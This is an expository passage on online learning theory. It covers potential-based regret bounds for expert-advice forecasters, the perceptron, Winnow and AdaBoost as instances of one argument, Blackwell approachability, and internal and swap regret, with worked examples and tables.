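This is a slope over a whole step rather than a derivative. The probability is ½ when the experts are level. The potential is flat for gaps above γ√t, so an expert clearly further behind than this gets no weight. After 10,000 rounds, the threshold is about 131.

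A warm-up period would not help the forecaster, because an opponent can force regret arbitrarily close to 0.653√n again and again later in the game. If the forecaster draws its actions at random, an opponent that sees the earlier draws and decides when to stop can force slightly more regret, since it can wait for the forecaster to have an unlucky streak. Harvey and colleagues conjecture that as the number of experts N grows, the optimal regret approaches √((n/2) ln N), as it does when the horizon is known.

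### Clocks that depend on the losses

All the bounds so far grow with the number of rounds, even if nothing happens in most of them. AdaNormalHedge, from Luo and Schapire (2015), in *Achieving All with No Parameters*, gives each expert its own clock. An earlier version of the algorithm, in *A Drifting-Games Analysis for Online Learning and Applications to Boosting* (2014), used the round number t as the clock. The new one uses C_i, the sum of the absolute values |r_{i,s}| of the instantaneous regrets towards expert i. The potential is exp((R_i)₊²/(3C_i)), and the weight is again a slope over a whole step, so the forecaster doesn't have to search for a scale. The average potential can rise, but it stays below B = 5/2 + (3/2) ln(1 + n). With equal starting weights, the regret towards expert i is at most

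√(3C_i (ln N + ln B + 1)).

Even if C_i = n, this is about 567 for 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, far below the finite-round bound for NormalHedge.

The bound is much smaller on easy data. Suppose the losses are independent from round to round and one expert's expected loss is always lower than every other expert's by at least α. Luo and Schapire show that the expected regret to this expert is then at most 3(ln N + ln B + 1)/α. With 1,000 experts and α = 0.1, this bound is about 330 after a million rounds, compared with about 5,760 in the worst case.

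Squint, which Koolen and Van Erven introduced in 2015, avoids choosing a learning rate by averaging over all rates between 0 and ½. Its clock V_i is the sum of the squared instantaneous regrets towards expert i, and its potential is

Φ(R, V) = ∫₀^{½} (e^{ηR − η²V} − 1)/η dη.

*A Short Note on a Variant of the Squint Algorithm* (Luo, 2026) proves that the total potential never rises. A step r multiplies the exponential by e^{ηr − η²r²}, which is at most 1 + ηr whenever ηr ≥ −½. Integrating over η shows that each expert's potential rises by at most r times the slope of Φ in R. The weights are proportional to these slopes, so by the Blackwell condition the increases sum to at most 0. Since the total starts at 0, it never exceeds 0.

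For 1,000 experts and 10,000 rounds, the resulting bound on the regret against the best expert is about 800 if V_i = 10,000 and about 124 if V_i = 100. Luo also presents a variant in which all experts share one clock.

Freund, Harvey and colleagues (2026) explain how fast a shared clock should run in *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge*. They choose a potential that satisfies the backward heat equation, which means its derivative in time is minus half its second derivative in the regret. If the clock τ advances by Δ, the total potential falls by about Δ/2 times the sum of the experts' second derivatives. The losses in the same round raise it by about half the sum, over experts, of each expert's second derivative times r_i². The two effects cancel if Δ is the average of r_i², weighted by the second derivatives. If all experts lose the same amount in a round, every r_i is 0 and the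 clock does not advance.

Their version of NormalHedge uses the potential τ^{−½} exp((R_i)₊²/(2τ)) and keeps the total exactly constant. If V is the sum of these weighted averages over all rounds, the ε-quantile regret is at most

√((τ₀ + 2V)(ln(τ₀ + 2V) + 2 ln(1/ε))).

The starting time τ₀ is large, about 8,700 for 10 experts and losses between 0 and 1. The bound on the regret against the best expert therefore starts at about 345. The tuned exponential bound reaches that value only after about 100,000 rounds.

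Freund and colleagues have since improved the bound to order √((V + ln N) ln(1/ε)), with a lower bound of the same order. Luo has shown that no forecaster can achieve a bound of this form for all ε if V weights the squared regrets by the forecaster's own probabilities instead of by second derivatives.

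## The perceptron and AdaBoost as cases of the same argument

In every forecaster so far, r_t has been a vector of regrets, but the proof of Theorem 2.1 does not depend on this. The theorem holds for any vectors r_1, r_2, … that satisfy

∇Φ(R_{t−1}) · r_t ≤ 0,

where R_t is again their running sum. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi built their 2003 paper on this observation. It treats the perceptron, Weighted Majority, Hedge, regret matching and the boosting algorithm AdaBoost as cases of one strategy.

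To fit an algorithm into this form, one must identify r_t, explain why the inequality holds, and work out what a bound on the potential implies. A forecaster with expert advice ensures the inequality through its choice of prediction. The perceptron changes R only in rounds where the inequality holds anyway, and AdaBoost relies on another algorithm to supply a suitable vector.

### The perceptron

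Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron sorts objects into two classes. In round t it receives a list x_t of N numbers that describe an object, such as the word counts of an email. It predicts the label, +1 or −1, by taking the sign of w · x_t, where w is a vector of weights, and then learns the true label y_t. The 2006 book describes such algorithms as prediction with side information, in which the experts are linear functions of x_t. There are infinitely many of these experts, but the perceptron stores only the N weights in w.

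The weights are the gradient of a potential, w = ∇Φ(R_{t−1}). After a mistake the algorithm sets r_t = y_t x_t, and after a correct prediction it sets r_t = 0. If we count w · x_t = 0 as a mistake, the algorithm errs exactly when

y_t w · x_t ≤ 0.

The left-hand side is ∇Φ(R_{t−1}) · r_t, so every mistake satisfies the Blackwell condition. A correct prediction would make the inner product positive, but the algorithm then leaves R unchanged.

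The original perceptron uses the squared length Φ(u) = Σ u_i², whose gradient at R is 2R. Negative entries also contribute to this potential, so a forecaster with expert advice may have no prediction that satisfies the Blackwell condition. The perceptron does not have this problem because the condition holds whenever it makes a mistake.

Suppose every x_t has length at most X. Each mistake changes the potential by 2y_t R_{t−1} · x_t + ‖x_t‖². This change is at most X², so after m mistakes the length of R is at most X√m.

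A bound on the number of mistakes also needs a lower limit on this length, which comes from the margin. Suppose some vector u of length 1 classifies every object correctly with room to spare, so that y_t u · x_t ≥ γ for all t and some positive γ. Every mistake then adds at least γ to u · R. Since u has length 1, u · R cannot exceed the length of R. Therefore

mγ ≤ u · R ≤ X√m, and hence m ≤ (X/γ)².

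This is the classical perceptron convergence theorem of the early 1960s. The bound contains neither the number of rounds nor the number of coordinates.

In the following example, all objects have length 1 and the perceptron errs in each of the first three rounds. The ceiling is the upper bound on the potential, and here it equals the number of mistakes.

| Round | x_t | y_t | R_{t−1} · x_t | R_t | Φ(R_t) | Ceiling |
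|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.8, 0.6) | +1 | 0 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (−0.6, 0.8) | −1 | 0 | (1.4, −0.2) | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | (0, 1) | +1 | −0.2 | (1.4, 0.8) | 2.6 | 3 |

From then on, the perceptron classifies all three objects correctly. The largest possible margin for them is about 0.316, so the theorem allows up to 10 mistakes.

If no vector separates the two classes, a similar bound holds with an extra term. Let D be the sum, over the rounds with mistakes, of the amounts by which y_t u · x_t falls short of γ. Then u · R is at least mγ − D, and

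m ≤ D/γ + (X/γ)√m.

### Other potentials for the perceptron

Grove, Littlestone and Schuurmans studied a family of such algorithms, which they called quasi-additive. Each algorithm adds up the vectors y_t x_t from its mistakes and applies an increasing function to every coordinate of the sum to get the weights. For the p-norm perceptron, the potential is ‖u‖_p² and the weight of coordinate i is proportional to |R_i|^{p−1}, with the sign of R_i. The curvature is the same as for the polynomial potential, so each mistake raises the potential by at most (p − 1)X_p², where X_p is the largest p-norm of any x_t. Hölder's inequality replaces the step that compared u · R with the length of R, and the bound becomes

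m ≤ (p − 1)X_p²/γ².

Here the margin γ belongs to a vector u whose q-norm is 1, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

With the exponential potential, the algorithm is a version of Littlestone's Winnow. Now u must have nonnegative entries that sum to 1, so u · R is at most the largest entry of R and therefore at most the potential. If no entry of any x_t exceeds 1 in size,

mγ ≤ (ln N)/η + mη/2.

With η = γ this gives m ≤ 2(ln N)/γ².

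The best choice depends on the data. Suppose each object has 1,000 features, each +1 or −1, and its label is the majority vote of three of them.

| Potential | Bound on mistakes |
|---|---|
| Squared length | 3,000 |
| p-norm, p = 2 ln N | 267 |
| Exponential, η = 1/3 | 124 |

The last two bounds are smaller because they grow with the logarithm of the number of features when the number of relevant features is fixed. Setting η in the exponential version requires knowing the margin. The other two versions need no learning rate, because multiplying R by a positive constant does not change the sign of w · x_t. If some relevant features count with the opposite sign, the exponential version also needs a negated copy of every feature, which raises its bound to about 137.

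The order reverses when each object has a single nonzero feature, equal to 1, and each feature has its own label. The perceptron's bound is then 1,000, while the bound for p = 2 ln N is about 4.7 million. Both algorithms make at most one mistake per feature, so the larger bound is loose and does not show that its algorithm is worse.

PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning means learning from random examples rather than from an arbitrary sequence. *PAC Analogues of Winnow and Perceptron via Boosting the Margin* uses boosting to derive bounds for this setting that are close to those of the p-norm algorithms, and suggests that boosting and online learning are related.

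### AdaBoost

Boosting combines many rules, each only slightly better than guessing, into one accurate rule. In AdaBoost, which Freund and Schapire published in 1997, the booster has N training examples with known labels y_i. In each round it assigns every example a weight q_i, where the weights sum to 1, and passes the weighted examples to another algorithm, the weak learner. The weak learner returns a rule h_t that labels every example +1 or −1. The error ε of this rule is the total weight of the examples it mislabels. The final rule is a weighted vote in which h_t has weight α_t.

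The training examples take the place of the experts. The vector r_t has the entries

r_{i,t} = −α_t y_i h_t(x_i),

so an example's entry is −α_t if the rule classifies it correctly and +α_t if not. The sum R_i is negative when the weighted vote so far is right about example i, and positive when it is wrong. The potential is Φ(u) = ln Σ e^{u_i}, which is the exponential potential with η = 1. Its gradient gives the weights q_i, which are proportional to e^{R_i}, so the weak learner has to concentrate on the examples that the vote still gets wrong.

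The inner product of the weights and the step is

εα_t − (1 − ε)α_t = −α_t(1 − 2ε).

It is strictly negative whenever the rule is better than chance. The booster chooses only the weights and the step size, and the weak learner determines the direction.

Theorem 2.1 discards the first-order term, so it would only show that the potential does not rise much. The booster needs the potential to fall, so the proof has to keep this term. With it, the potential changes in one round by at most

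−α_t(1 − 2ε) + α_t²/2.

The best step is α_t = 1 − 2ε, which lowers the potential by at least (1 − 2ε)²/2. The potential starts at ln N, where N is the number of examples. Any example that the vote gets wrong or is tied on contributes at least 1 to the sum Σ e^{R_i}, so the potential cannot be negative while such an example remains. With 1,000 examples and ε = 0.4 in every round, the potential becomes negative after at most 346 rounds, and the vote then classifies every example correctly.

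A direct calculation improves this figure slightly. In one round, Σ e^{R_i} changes by exactly the factor

(1 − ε)e^{−α_t} + εe^{α_t}.

This factor is smallest at α_t = ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), where it equals 2√(ε(1 − ε)). The lecture slides *Foundations of Machine Learning Boosting* give the same step and factor for AdaBoost. For ε = 0.4 the factor is 2√0.24, or about 0.98, and 1,000 × (2√0.24)^t falls below 1 after 339 rounds. The vote then classifies every training example correctly.

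If a rule errs on four of ten equally weighted examples, the step is α ≈ 0.203. After the step, the four wrong examples contribute about 1.225 each to the sum and the six correct ones about 0.816 each, so the sum falls from 10 to about 9.80. Each group contributes about 4.90, half of the total, so the rule's error under the new weights is exactly ½, and a further step along it would no longer lower the potential.

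If the error varies, the factors for the individual rounds multiply. AdaBoost computes each step from the error of the current rule, so it requires no advance estimate of how good the rules will be. The product also bounds the share of training examples that the vote gets wrong. For ε = 0.4, this share is at most 13% after 100 rounds.

*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for $\ell_\infty$ Contractions* (2026) gives the same potential argument with a factor of √3/2 per round, which corresponds to ε = ¼. The paper's own algorithm amplifies the answers of an imperfect oracle, and its analysis is a modified version of this argument.

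### Boosting as a game against the weak learner

The regret bound for Hedge gives another proof that boosting works. Cesa-Bianchi's *Regret, Games, and Boosting* uses Hedge to choose the distribution over the training examples. An example's loss in a round is 1 if the weak rule classifies it correctly and 0 otherwise. If every rule has a weighted error of at most 0.4, Hedge loses at least 0.6 per round. The regret bound limits how far any example's average loss can fall below Hedge's. Once the bound is below 0.1 per round, every example has an average loss above ½, so more than half of the rules classify it correctly and a simple majority vote is right on every example.

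With the tuned bound for exponential weights, this requires √((ln N)/(2n)) < 0.1, or at least 346 rounds for 1,000 examples. The potential with a fixed step gives the same number because the two algorithms use the same weights. A step of α = 0.2 corresponds to Hedge with η = 0.4, since a correct and an incorrect classification differ by 2α in R.

The minimax theorem explains why a weak learner can be enough. Cesa-Bianchi shows that some weighted vote of the rules is right on every example exactly when, for each distribution over the examples, at least one rule has error below ½. Linear programming could find such a vote, but boosting is a simple and efficient alternative.

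Boosting requires a weak learner with error below ½ only when both kinds of mistake have the same cost. If a false positive costs c₊ and a false negative costs c₋, the weak learner's expected cost must be below c₊c₋/(c₊ + c₋). With c₊ = 1 and c₋ = 0.25, this threshold is 0.2. Predicting "positive" at random with probability 0.2 has an expected cost of 0.2 whatever the label, so a weak learner that guarantees only 0.2 may have learned nothing. Any guarantee below the threshold is enough for boosting.

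*Of Dice and Games* (2024) shows that with two classes, a weak guarantee is either trivial or sufficient for boosting. With more classes, there are also intermediate guarantees, which allow a learner to do better than trivial guessing but not to reach arbitrary accuracy.

### Weighted Majority and Hedge

Weighted Majority fits the perceptron's pattern if x_t is the list of the experts' votes, each +1 or −1, and the algorithm updates only after its own mistakes. With the exponential potential, a weighted vote errs exactly when the inner product is at most 0. The best expert, with m* mistakes, has an entry of at least m − 2m* in R, so

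m − 2m* ≤ (ln N)/η + mη/2.

A mistake multiplies an expert's relative weight by β = e^{−2η}. For 16 experts, m* = 100 and β = ½, this inequality gives a bound of 251 mistakes, and the direct argument gives 250. The vector here is not the regret vector, for which the deterministic vote can violate the Blackwell condition. Hedge uses the regret vector and satisfies the condition because it randomises.

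### New variants and lost constants

The general form lets us change the potential without a new proof. For example, regret matching can replace Hedge in the boosting game. Examples with no positive regret then get zero weight, so the weak learner can ignore them. However, the guarantee is much weaker. For 1,000 examples and an error of 0.4, the bound √(nN) requires more than 100,000 rounds. With p = 2 ln N, about 3,484 rounds are enough.

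The choice of r_t also affects the bound. In the boosting game, Theorem 2.1 applied to Hedge's regret vector gives a bound of √(2n ln N), which guarantees success only after about 1,382 rounds. The same curvature estimate gives 346 rounds when it is applied to AdaBoost's vector and the first-order term is kept. AdaBoost's entries are ±α, centred on zero, whereas an individual regret can be almost as large as the full range of the losses. Subtracting the same number from every entry leaves the exponential weights unchanged but can reduce C(r).

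Even with a well-chosen vector, the general curvature estimate is less accurate when the steps are large. For boosting with 1,000 examples, the difference is negligible when the weak rules are poor but grows as they improve.

| Error of each weak rule | Rounds, curvature estimate | Rounds, exact factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 346 | 339 |
| 0.25 | 56 | 49 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 14 |
| 0.01 | 15 | 5 |

The halving method, which opens Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's book, is an extreme case. It applies when one expert never errs. The method follows the majority of the experts that have been right so far and, whenever that majority is wrong, discards those that erred. Every mistake removes at least half of the remaining experts, so with 1,000 experts the method makes at most 9 mistakes. Discarding an expert corresponds to an infinite learning rate, which makes the curvature estimate infinite too. The best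 finite rate in the inequality for Weighted Majority is η = 1, which guarantees at most 13 mistakes.

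## Blackwell's approachability theorem and goals other than beating the best expert

The inequality ∇Φ(R_{t−1}) · r_t ≤ 0 is useful for vectors other than regrets, as in the perceptron and AdaBoost. It goes back to Blackwell, who asked in 1956 what a player can guarantee in a repeated game with vector payoffs. Low regret is one case of his theorem, which a player can also use to determine whether some other goal is achievable.

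### Games with vector payoffs

In an ordinary zero-sum game, the payoff is a single number that one player wants to keep low and the opponent wants to keep high. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, such a game has a value V. The player has a mixed action (a probability distribution over actions) that keeps the expected payoff at most V, and the opponent has one that keeps it at least V, so it does not matter who reveals a mixed action first.

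Vectors have no such order from low to high, so the player instead chooses a target set S and tries to keep the payoff inside it. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) shows with a small example that it does matter who moves first in this case. The player picks a number x between 0 and 1, the opponent picks y, and the payoff is the point (x, y). The target set is the diagonal, where x = y. A player who knows y in advance can choose x = y, but no single x works for every y.

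Blackwell solved this by considering only the average payoff over many rounds. A set S is approachable if the player has a strategy that drives the distance between the average payoff and S to zero, whatever the opponent does. In the example, let x be a forecaster's stated probability of rain, and let y be 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster says ½ on the first day, then says 0 whenever the average forecast is above the frequency of rain and 1 whenever it is below. The sum of the forecasts always differs from the number of rainy days by ½, so the gap between the two averages after t days is 1/(2t).

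This strategy requires the forecaster to learn whether it rained. Katz's *Infinitely Repeatable Games*, which comes from a 1959 thesis that Blackwell supervised, studies how much the player has to know. A player who learns nothing about the opponent's past actions can approach a set only if some fixed mixed action keeps the expected payoff inside it. A player who sees the opponent's actions but forgets its own can still approach every convex set that a fully informed player can.

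### The theorem and its proof

A half-space consists of all points on one side of a hyperplane, {z : a · z ≤ c}. Approaching it depends only on the single number a · z, so the minimax theorem applies. The player can approach the half-space exactly when a single mixed action keeps the expected value of a · z at or below c against every action of the opponent. By Blackwell's theorem, a closed convex set is approachable exactly when every half-space that contains it is approachable.

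Blackwell's condition must hold for every half-space that contains the target set, not only for the half-spaces that define it. Suppose a player has two actions, with payoffs (1, 0) and (0, 1) whatever the opponent does, and wants both coordinates to be at most 0. The player can keep either coordinate at 0 by always playing the action whose payoff is 0 in that coordinate. But the coordinates of the average payoff always sum to 1, so the player cannot approach the target. The condition fails for the half-space z₁ + z₂ ≤ 0, which contains the target.

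One direction of the theorem is immediate, because a player who cannot approach a half-space cannot approach a set inside it. For the other direction, Blackwell gave a strategy. Let g(p, y) be the expected payoff when the player uses the mixed action p and the opponent plays y, and let ḡ_t be the average payoff after t rounds. In round t the player does the following.

1. If ḡ_{t−1} lies in S, play anything.
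2. Otherwise, find the point π of S closest to ḡ_{t−1}, and let u = ḡ_{t−1} − π.
3. Play a mixed action p for which u · (g(p, y) − π) ≤ 0 for every y.

Since S is convex and π is its closest point, all of S lies in the half-space u · (z − π) ≤ 0. That half-space is approachable by assumption, so the mixed action in step 3 exists.

To see why the distance shrinks, let d_t be the distance from ḡ_t to S, and suppose first that the player receives the expected payoff g_t = g(p, y) itself. The distance from ḡ_t to S is at most its distance to π, so

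t²d_t² ≤ ‖(t − 1)u + (g_t − π)‖² = (t − 1)²d_{t−1}² + ‖g_t − π‖² + 2(t − 1) u · (g_t − π).

Step 3 makes the last term at most 0. If all payoffs and the set S lie in a ball of radius 1 around the origin, the middle term is at most 4. Adding up the inequalities for n rounds gives n²d_n² ≤ 4n, and hence

d_n ≤ 2/√n.

This is the argument behind Theorem 2.1, with t²d_t² in place of the potential.

If the player draws its actions at random, the last term can be positive in a single round. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi point out that bounding these deviations directly gives only a rate of n^(−1/4), and that the player recovers n^(−1/2) by working with the average of the expected payoffs. The slower rate is a weakness of that proof, since *Approachability, Regret and Calibration* (Perchet, 2013) gives a short argument that achieves n^(−1/2) for the payoffs that actually occur. Given the history of play,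 the last term has an expected value of at most 0, so the expected squared distance is at most 4/n. After 10,000 rounds, the expected distance is at most 0.02, and the probability that the distance ever reaches 0.1 again is at most 8%.

*Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent* (Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the inequality in step 3 fails in m rounds, the strategy's bound grows by a factor of at most √(1 + 2m), so four failures at most triple it.

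### A second test

A set can lie in infinitely many half-spaces, so checking them all may be awkward. Blackwell also gave an equivalent test, in which a closed convex set S is approachable exactly when, for every mixed action of the opponent, the player has a response whose expected payoff lies in S. This response can depend on the opponent's mixed action, even though the player never knows that action during the game.

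The two tests are equivalent. Suppose first that the player can answer every mixed action of the opponent with an expected payoff in S. Then, in the scalar game for any half-space containing S, the player can keep the payoff at or below the half-space's threshold when it moves second. By the minimax theorem, it can also do so when it moves first, so the half-space test holds. Conversely, suppose that some mixed action of the opponent leaves the player no response in S. The expected payoffs the player can obtain against that action form a convex set disjoint from S. A hyperplane separates the two sets, and the half-space on S's side of it fails the half-space test.

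The second test requires S to be convex. For a closed set that is not convex, Perchet uses the projection strategy's requirement that every point outside S have at least one closest point π in S for which step 3 is possible. This condition is sufficient for approachability, and a result by Xavier Spinat shows that it is almost necessary.

### Low regret as a target set

In prediction with expert advice, the instantaneous regret vector r_t serves as the payoff. The average payoff is R_t/t, and the regret per round vanishes when R_t/t approaches the non-positive orthant, the set of vectors with no positive entry.

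Every half-space that contains the orthant has a normal vector a without negative entries. If some a_i were negative, the player could make a · z as large as it liked inside the orthant by lowering z_i. It is enough to consider half-spaces through the origin, a · z ≤ 0. The player therefore needs a distribution p over actions such that

Σ a_i [ℓ(p, y) − ℓ(i, y)] ≤ 0

for every outcome y. The choice p = a/Σa_i makes the left-hand side exactly 0, just as normalising the gradient did for randomised forecasters. The normal vector of the half-space, divided by its total, is thus itself the mixed action that the test asks for. Every half-space passes, and vanishing regret per round is always possible.

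The projection strategy then becomes regret matching. The player finds the point of the orthant closest to R_{t−1}/(t − 1) by replacing every positive entry with 0, so u consists of the positive parts of the average regrets. Normalising u gives the weights. In the weather example, the closest point after two rounds is the origin, and the weights are again ¾ and ¼.

For losses between 0 and 1, no entry of r_t − π exceeds 2 in absolute value, so the general proof bounds the length of the positive regrets by 2√(nN). The factor of 2 can be removed because the orthant is a cone, meaning that it contains every nonnegative multiple of its points. The proof can therefore compare ḡ_t with ((t − 1)/t)π instead of π, which replaces ‖g_t − π‖² with ‖g_t‖² and gives the earlier bound √(nN).

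### Two meanings of "Blackwell condition"

Writers use the name "Blackwell condition" for two things. Lee and colleagues use it for the half-space test, a property of a game and a target set that one can check before the first round. The test requires that for every direction, some action keeps the payoff on the right side. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use it for the inequality ∇Φ(R_{t−1}) · r_t ≤ 0, which concerns one prediction at the current regret vector.

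If a game passes the half-space test, the player can satisfy the inequality in every round, but may still choose an action that violates it. The inequality can also hold in some rounds of a game that fails the test. For example, a forecaster that must answer yes or no without randomising cannot approach the orthant, but its answer satisfies the inequality whenever all the experts agree. Rokhlin treats the condition as a property of the loss function, which is close to the half-space test.

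### From distance to potential

The projection strategy always aims at the nearest point of S. Hart and Mas-Colell asked which other directions would work. Their player has a rule that assigns a direction Λ(x) to every point x outside S. When the average payoff is x, the player chooses a mixed action p for which

Λ(x) · g(p, y) ≤ max_{z∈S} Λ(x) · z

for every y. The expected payoff then lies no further out in the direction Λ(x) than S itself does. Hart and Mas-Colell place three requirements on the rule.

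1. The direction Λ(x) changes continuously with x.
2. There is a single function P, the potential, whose gradient at almost every x outside S is a positive multiple of Λ(x).
3. The direction separates x from S, which means that Λ(x) · x is strictly greater than Λ(x) · z for every z in S, and also greater than the maximum over S.

If S is approachable and the rule meets these requirements, the average payoff converges to S with probability 1. Hart and Mas-Colell give counterexamples showing that convergence can fail if any one of the requirements is dropped. The requirements depend only on S, so the same rule works in every game with bounded payoffs in which S is approachable.

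The proof first shows that the potential P is constant on the boundary of S and larger outside, so it acts as a generalised distance. The exception is when S is a slab between two parallel hyperplanes, where P may take a different constant on each. Measuring distance with the p-norm, for any p strictly between 1 and infinity, gives a valid rule for every approachable convex set. The ordinary distance, p = 2, gives Blackwell's strategy. For the orthant, the p-norm gives the polynomial weights, because multiplying the regret vector by 1/t does not change the direction of the gradient.

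Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem contains no rate. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi supply one for potentials that are convex and twice differentiable, zero on S and positive outside it. If all payoffs and S lie in the unit ball, the average Ā_n of the expected payoffs satisfies

Φ(Ā_n) ≤ 2B(ln n + 1)/n,

where B is the largest curvature of Φ in the ball, measured by the norm of its matrix of second derivatives.

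The proof is again a Taylor expansion. Since Ā_t = Ā_{t−1} + (g_t − Ā_{t−1})/t, the curvature term in round t is at most 2B/t². The player's choice ensures that ∇Φ · g_t is at most ∇Φ · z for some z in S. Convexity gives ∇Φ(x) · (z − x) ≤ −Φ(x), because Φ(z) = 0. Together,

Φ(Ā_t) ≤ (1 − 1/t) Φ(Ā_{t−1}) + 2B/t².

Multiplying by t and adding up the rounds leaves 2B(1 + ½ + … + 1/n), which is at most 2B(ln n + 1).

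The logarithm appears because the theorem allows a general potential. If the target is the origin and Φ is the squared distance, then B = 2, and the theorem bounds the distance after 10,000 rounds by about 0.064, whereas the direct proof gives 0.01. For the squared distance, ∇Φ(x) · (0 − x) equals −2Φ(x), while convexity alone guarantees only that it is at most −Φ(x). Using the exact value replaces 1 − 1/t with 1 − 2/t, which removes the logarithm.

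This theorem does not cover the exponential potential with fixed η, because that potential is not zero on the orthant. Perchet treats that case separately, using a potential argument that generalises exponential weights and controls the largest coordinate of the gap instead of its length.

### A procedure for a new goal

These results give a recipe for goals other than low regret.

1. Write the goal as a vector payoff and a closed convex target set S.
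2. Check that S is approachable, with either test.
3. In each round, compute the direction u from the average payoff, by projection or from the gradient of a potential.
4. Solve the zero-sum game in which the payoff is the single number u · g, and play the optimal mixed action.

With N actions and M outcomes, the game in step 4 is an N × M table of numbers, and linear programming solves it. If S passes the test, the game's value is at most the maximum of u · z over S, so the optimal mixed action always satisfies the inequality.

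Suppose a driver chooses every morning between a toll motorway, on which the driver is never late, and a free back road, on which the driver is late on busy days. The driver wants to pay the toll on no more days than were busy, and to be late on at most a quarter of all days. Each day's payoff has two entries. The first adds 1 if the driver pays the toll and subtracts 1 if the day is busy. The second is ¾ if the driver is late and −¼ otherwise. The target set for the average payoff is the non-positive orthant.

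No mixed action guarantees this in a single round, because any chance of taking the motorway exceeds the first limit on a quiet day, and always taking the back road exceeds the second on a busy day. But the goal passes the second test. If a day is busy with probability q, the driver can take the motorway with probability q. The driver pays on a share q of days and is late with probability q(1 − q), which is at most ¼. The limit of a quarter cannot be lowered, because when q = ½, a driver who pays at most half of the time is late at least a quarter of the time.

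Suppose that after 20 days the driver has taken the back road on all 9 busy days and the motorway on the 11 quiet ones. The average payoff is (11/20 − 9/20, 9/20 − ¼) = (0.1, 0.2), so the direction is proportional to (1, 2). The zero-sum game for day 21 is as follows.

| | Busy day | Quiet day |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | −½ | ½ |
| Back road | ½ | −½ |

The driver has to choose each route with probability ½, which makes the expected entry 0 on either kind of day. Every payoff vector here has length at most 1.25 and the target is a cone, so the expected distance from the target after n days is at most 1.25/√n, or about 0.04 after 1,000 days.

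### Internal regret

A forecaster can do as well as the best single action and still make a systematic mistake. Internal regret detects such mistakes by asking how much the forecaster would have gained by playing action j every time it played action i. For each ordered pair of different actions, the entry for round t is

r_{(i,j),t} = p_{i,t} [ℓ(i, y_t) − ℓ(j, y_t)].

With N actions there are N(N − 1) entries. The ordinary regret is at most N times the largest internal regret, so keeping all internal regrets small also keeps the ordinary regret small. Small ordinary regret does not guarantee small internal regrets, even for exponential weights. In Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's counterexample, the game has three equal periods with the following losses.

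| Period | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The forecaster plays mostly A for two periods and switches to B at the start of the third. Action C would be better in the third period, but the forecaster gives it almost no weight because its earlier losses were so large. B is still the best single action overall, so the ordinary regret stays small. But the regret for playing B instead of C grows in proportion to n and is at least about n/9.

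To control internal regret, the forecaster applies a potential to the vector of all N(N − 1) entries. Write w_{ij} for the entry of the gradient that belongs to the pair (i, j). Collecting the terms with the same loss turns the inner product into

∇Φ · r_t = Σ_i ℓ(i, y_t) [ p_i Σ_j w_{ij} − Σ_k p_k w_{ki} ].

The Blackwell condition holds with equality for all losses if every bracket is 0. We can interpret w_{ij} as the rate at which probability flows from action i to action j. The first part of the bracket is then the flow out of action i and the second part is the flow into it, so the forecaster needs a distribution for which these flows are equal for every action.

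With two actions, suppose the gradient is 3 for replacing action 1 by action 2, and 1 for the reverse. The flows balance if 3p₁ = p₂, which gives the distribution (¼, ¾). The inner product is then

3 × ¼ × [ℓ(1, y) − ℓ(2, y)] + 1 × ¾ × [ℓ(2, y) − ℓ(1, y)] = 0.

A balanced distribution is a stationary distribution of a Markov chain, a process that jumps between actions with fixed probabilities. Dividing the rates by 4 gives a chain that leaves action 1 with probability ¾ and action 2 with probability ¼. If the chain starts from (¼, ¾), the probability of being at action 1 stays at ¼ after one step, since ¼ × ¼ + ¾ × ¼ = ¼. Any nonnegative gradient gives such a chain, and every finite chain has a stationary distribution, so a conforming distribution always exists.

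With more actions, the forecaster has to solve a system of N linear equations. If the only positive entries are w₁₂ = 2, w₂₃ = 1 and w₃₁ = 1, the solution is (1/5, 2/5, 2/5). Hart and Mas-Colell call finding such vectors "by no means a simple matter". In earlier work, they let players use the regrets directly as the probabilities of switching to another action.

Protecting against all N(N − 1) replacements increases the regret bound only modestly. With exponential weights, the internal regret is at most √((n/2) ln(N(N − 1))). For 10 actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is 150, compared with 107 for ordinary regret. The proof treats each replacement rule as an expert that copies the forecaster's distribution but moves the probability of action i to action j.

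Internal regret matters in game theory because of its link to correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a mediator draws a combination of actions and tells each player only that player's part, and no player can gain by playing a different action. If every player's internal regret per round goes to zero, the frequencies of the combinations they play approach the set of correlated equilibria.

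Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi extend the scheme to experts who are active only in some rounds, such as a meteorologist who works only in winter. An inactive expert contributes 0 to the regret vector. If which experts are active does not depend on the forecaster's random draw, the forecaster satisfies the Blackwell condition by normalising the weights over the active experts only.

### Swap regret

Swap regret lets the forecaster revise all its actions at once in hindsight, using any function that maps each action to a replacement. With N actions there are N^N such functions, which is 10 billion when N is 10. The forecaster does not have to track them all, because the best function picks the best replacement for each action separately. Swap regret is therefore at most N times the largest internal regret.

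The problem is harder when decisions are points in a general convex set, such as all ways of splitting traffic over a network. Minimising regret against every function from the set to itself is then intractable. Linear swap regret restricts the functions to affine maps φ(p) = Mp + a that send the set into itself. Until recently, the only efficient algorithm for general convex sets in d dimensions had a regret bound of order at least d⁴√n, and it ran a computationally intensive optimisation routine in every round.

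In *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability*, Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2026) reduce this to order d√n. Ignoring constants, the new bound is 1,000 times smaller for d = 10. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than order d√n on every convex set when n is at least of order d⁴.

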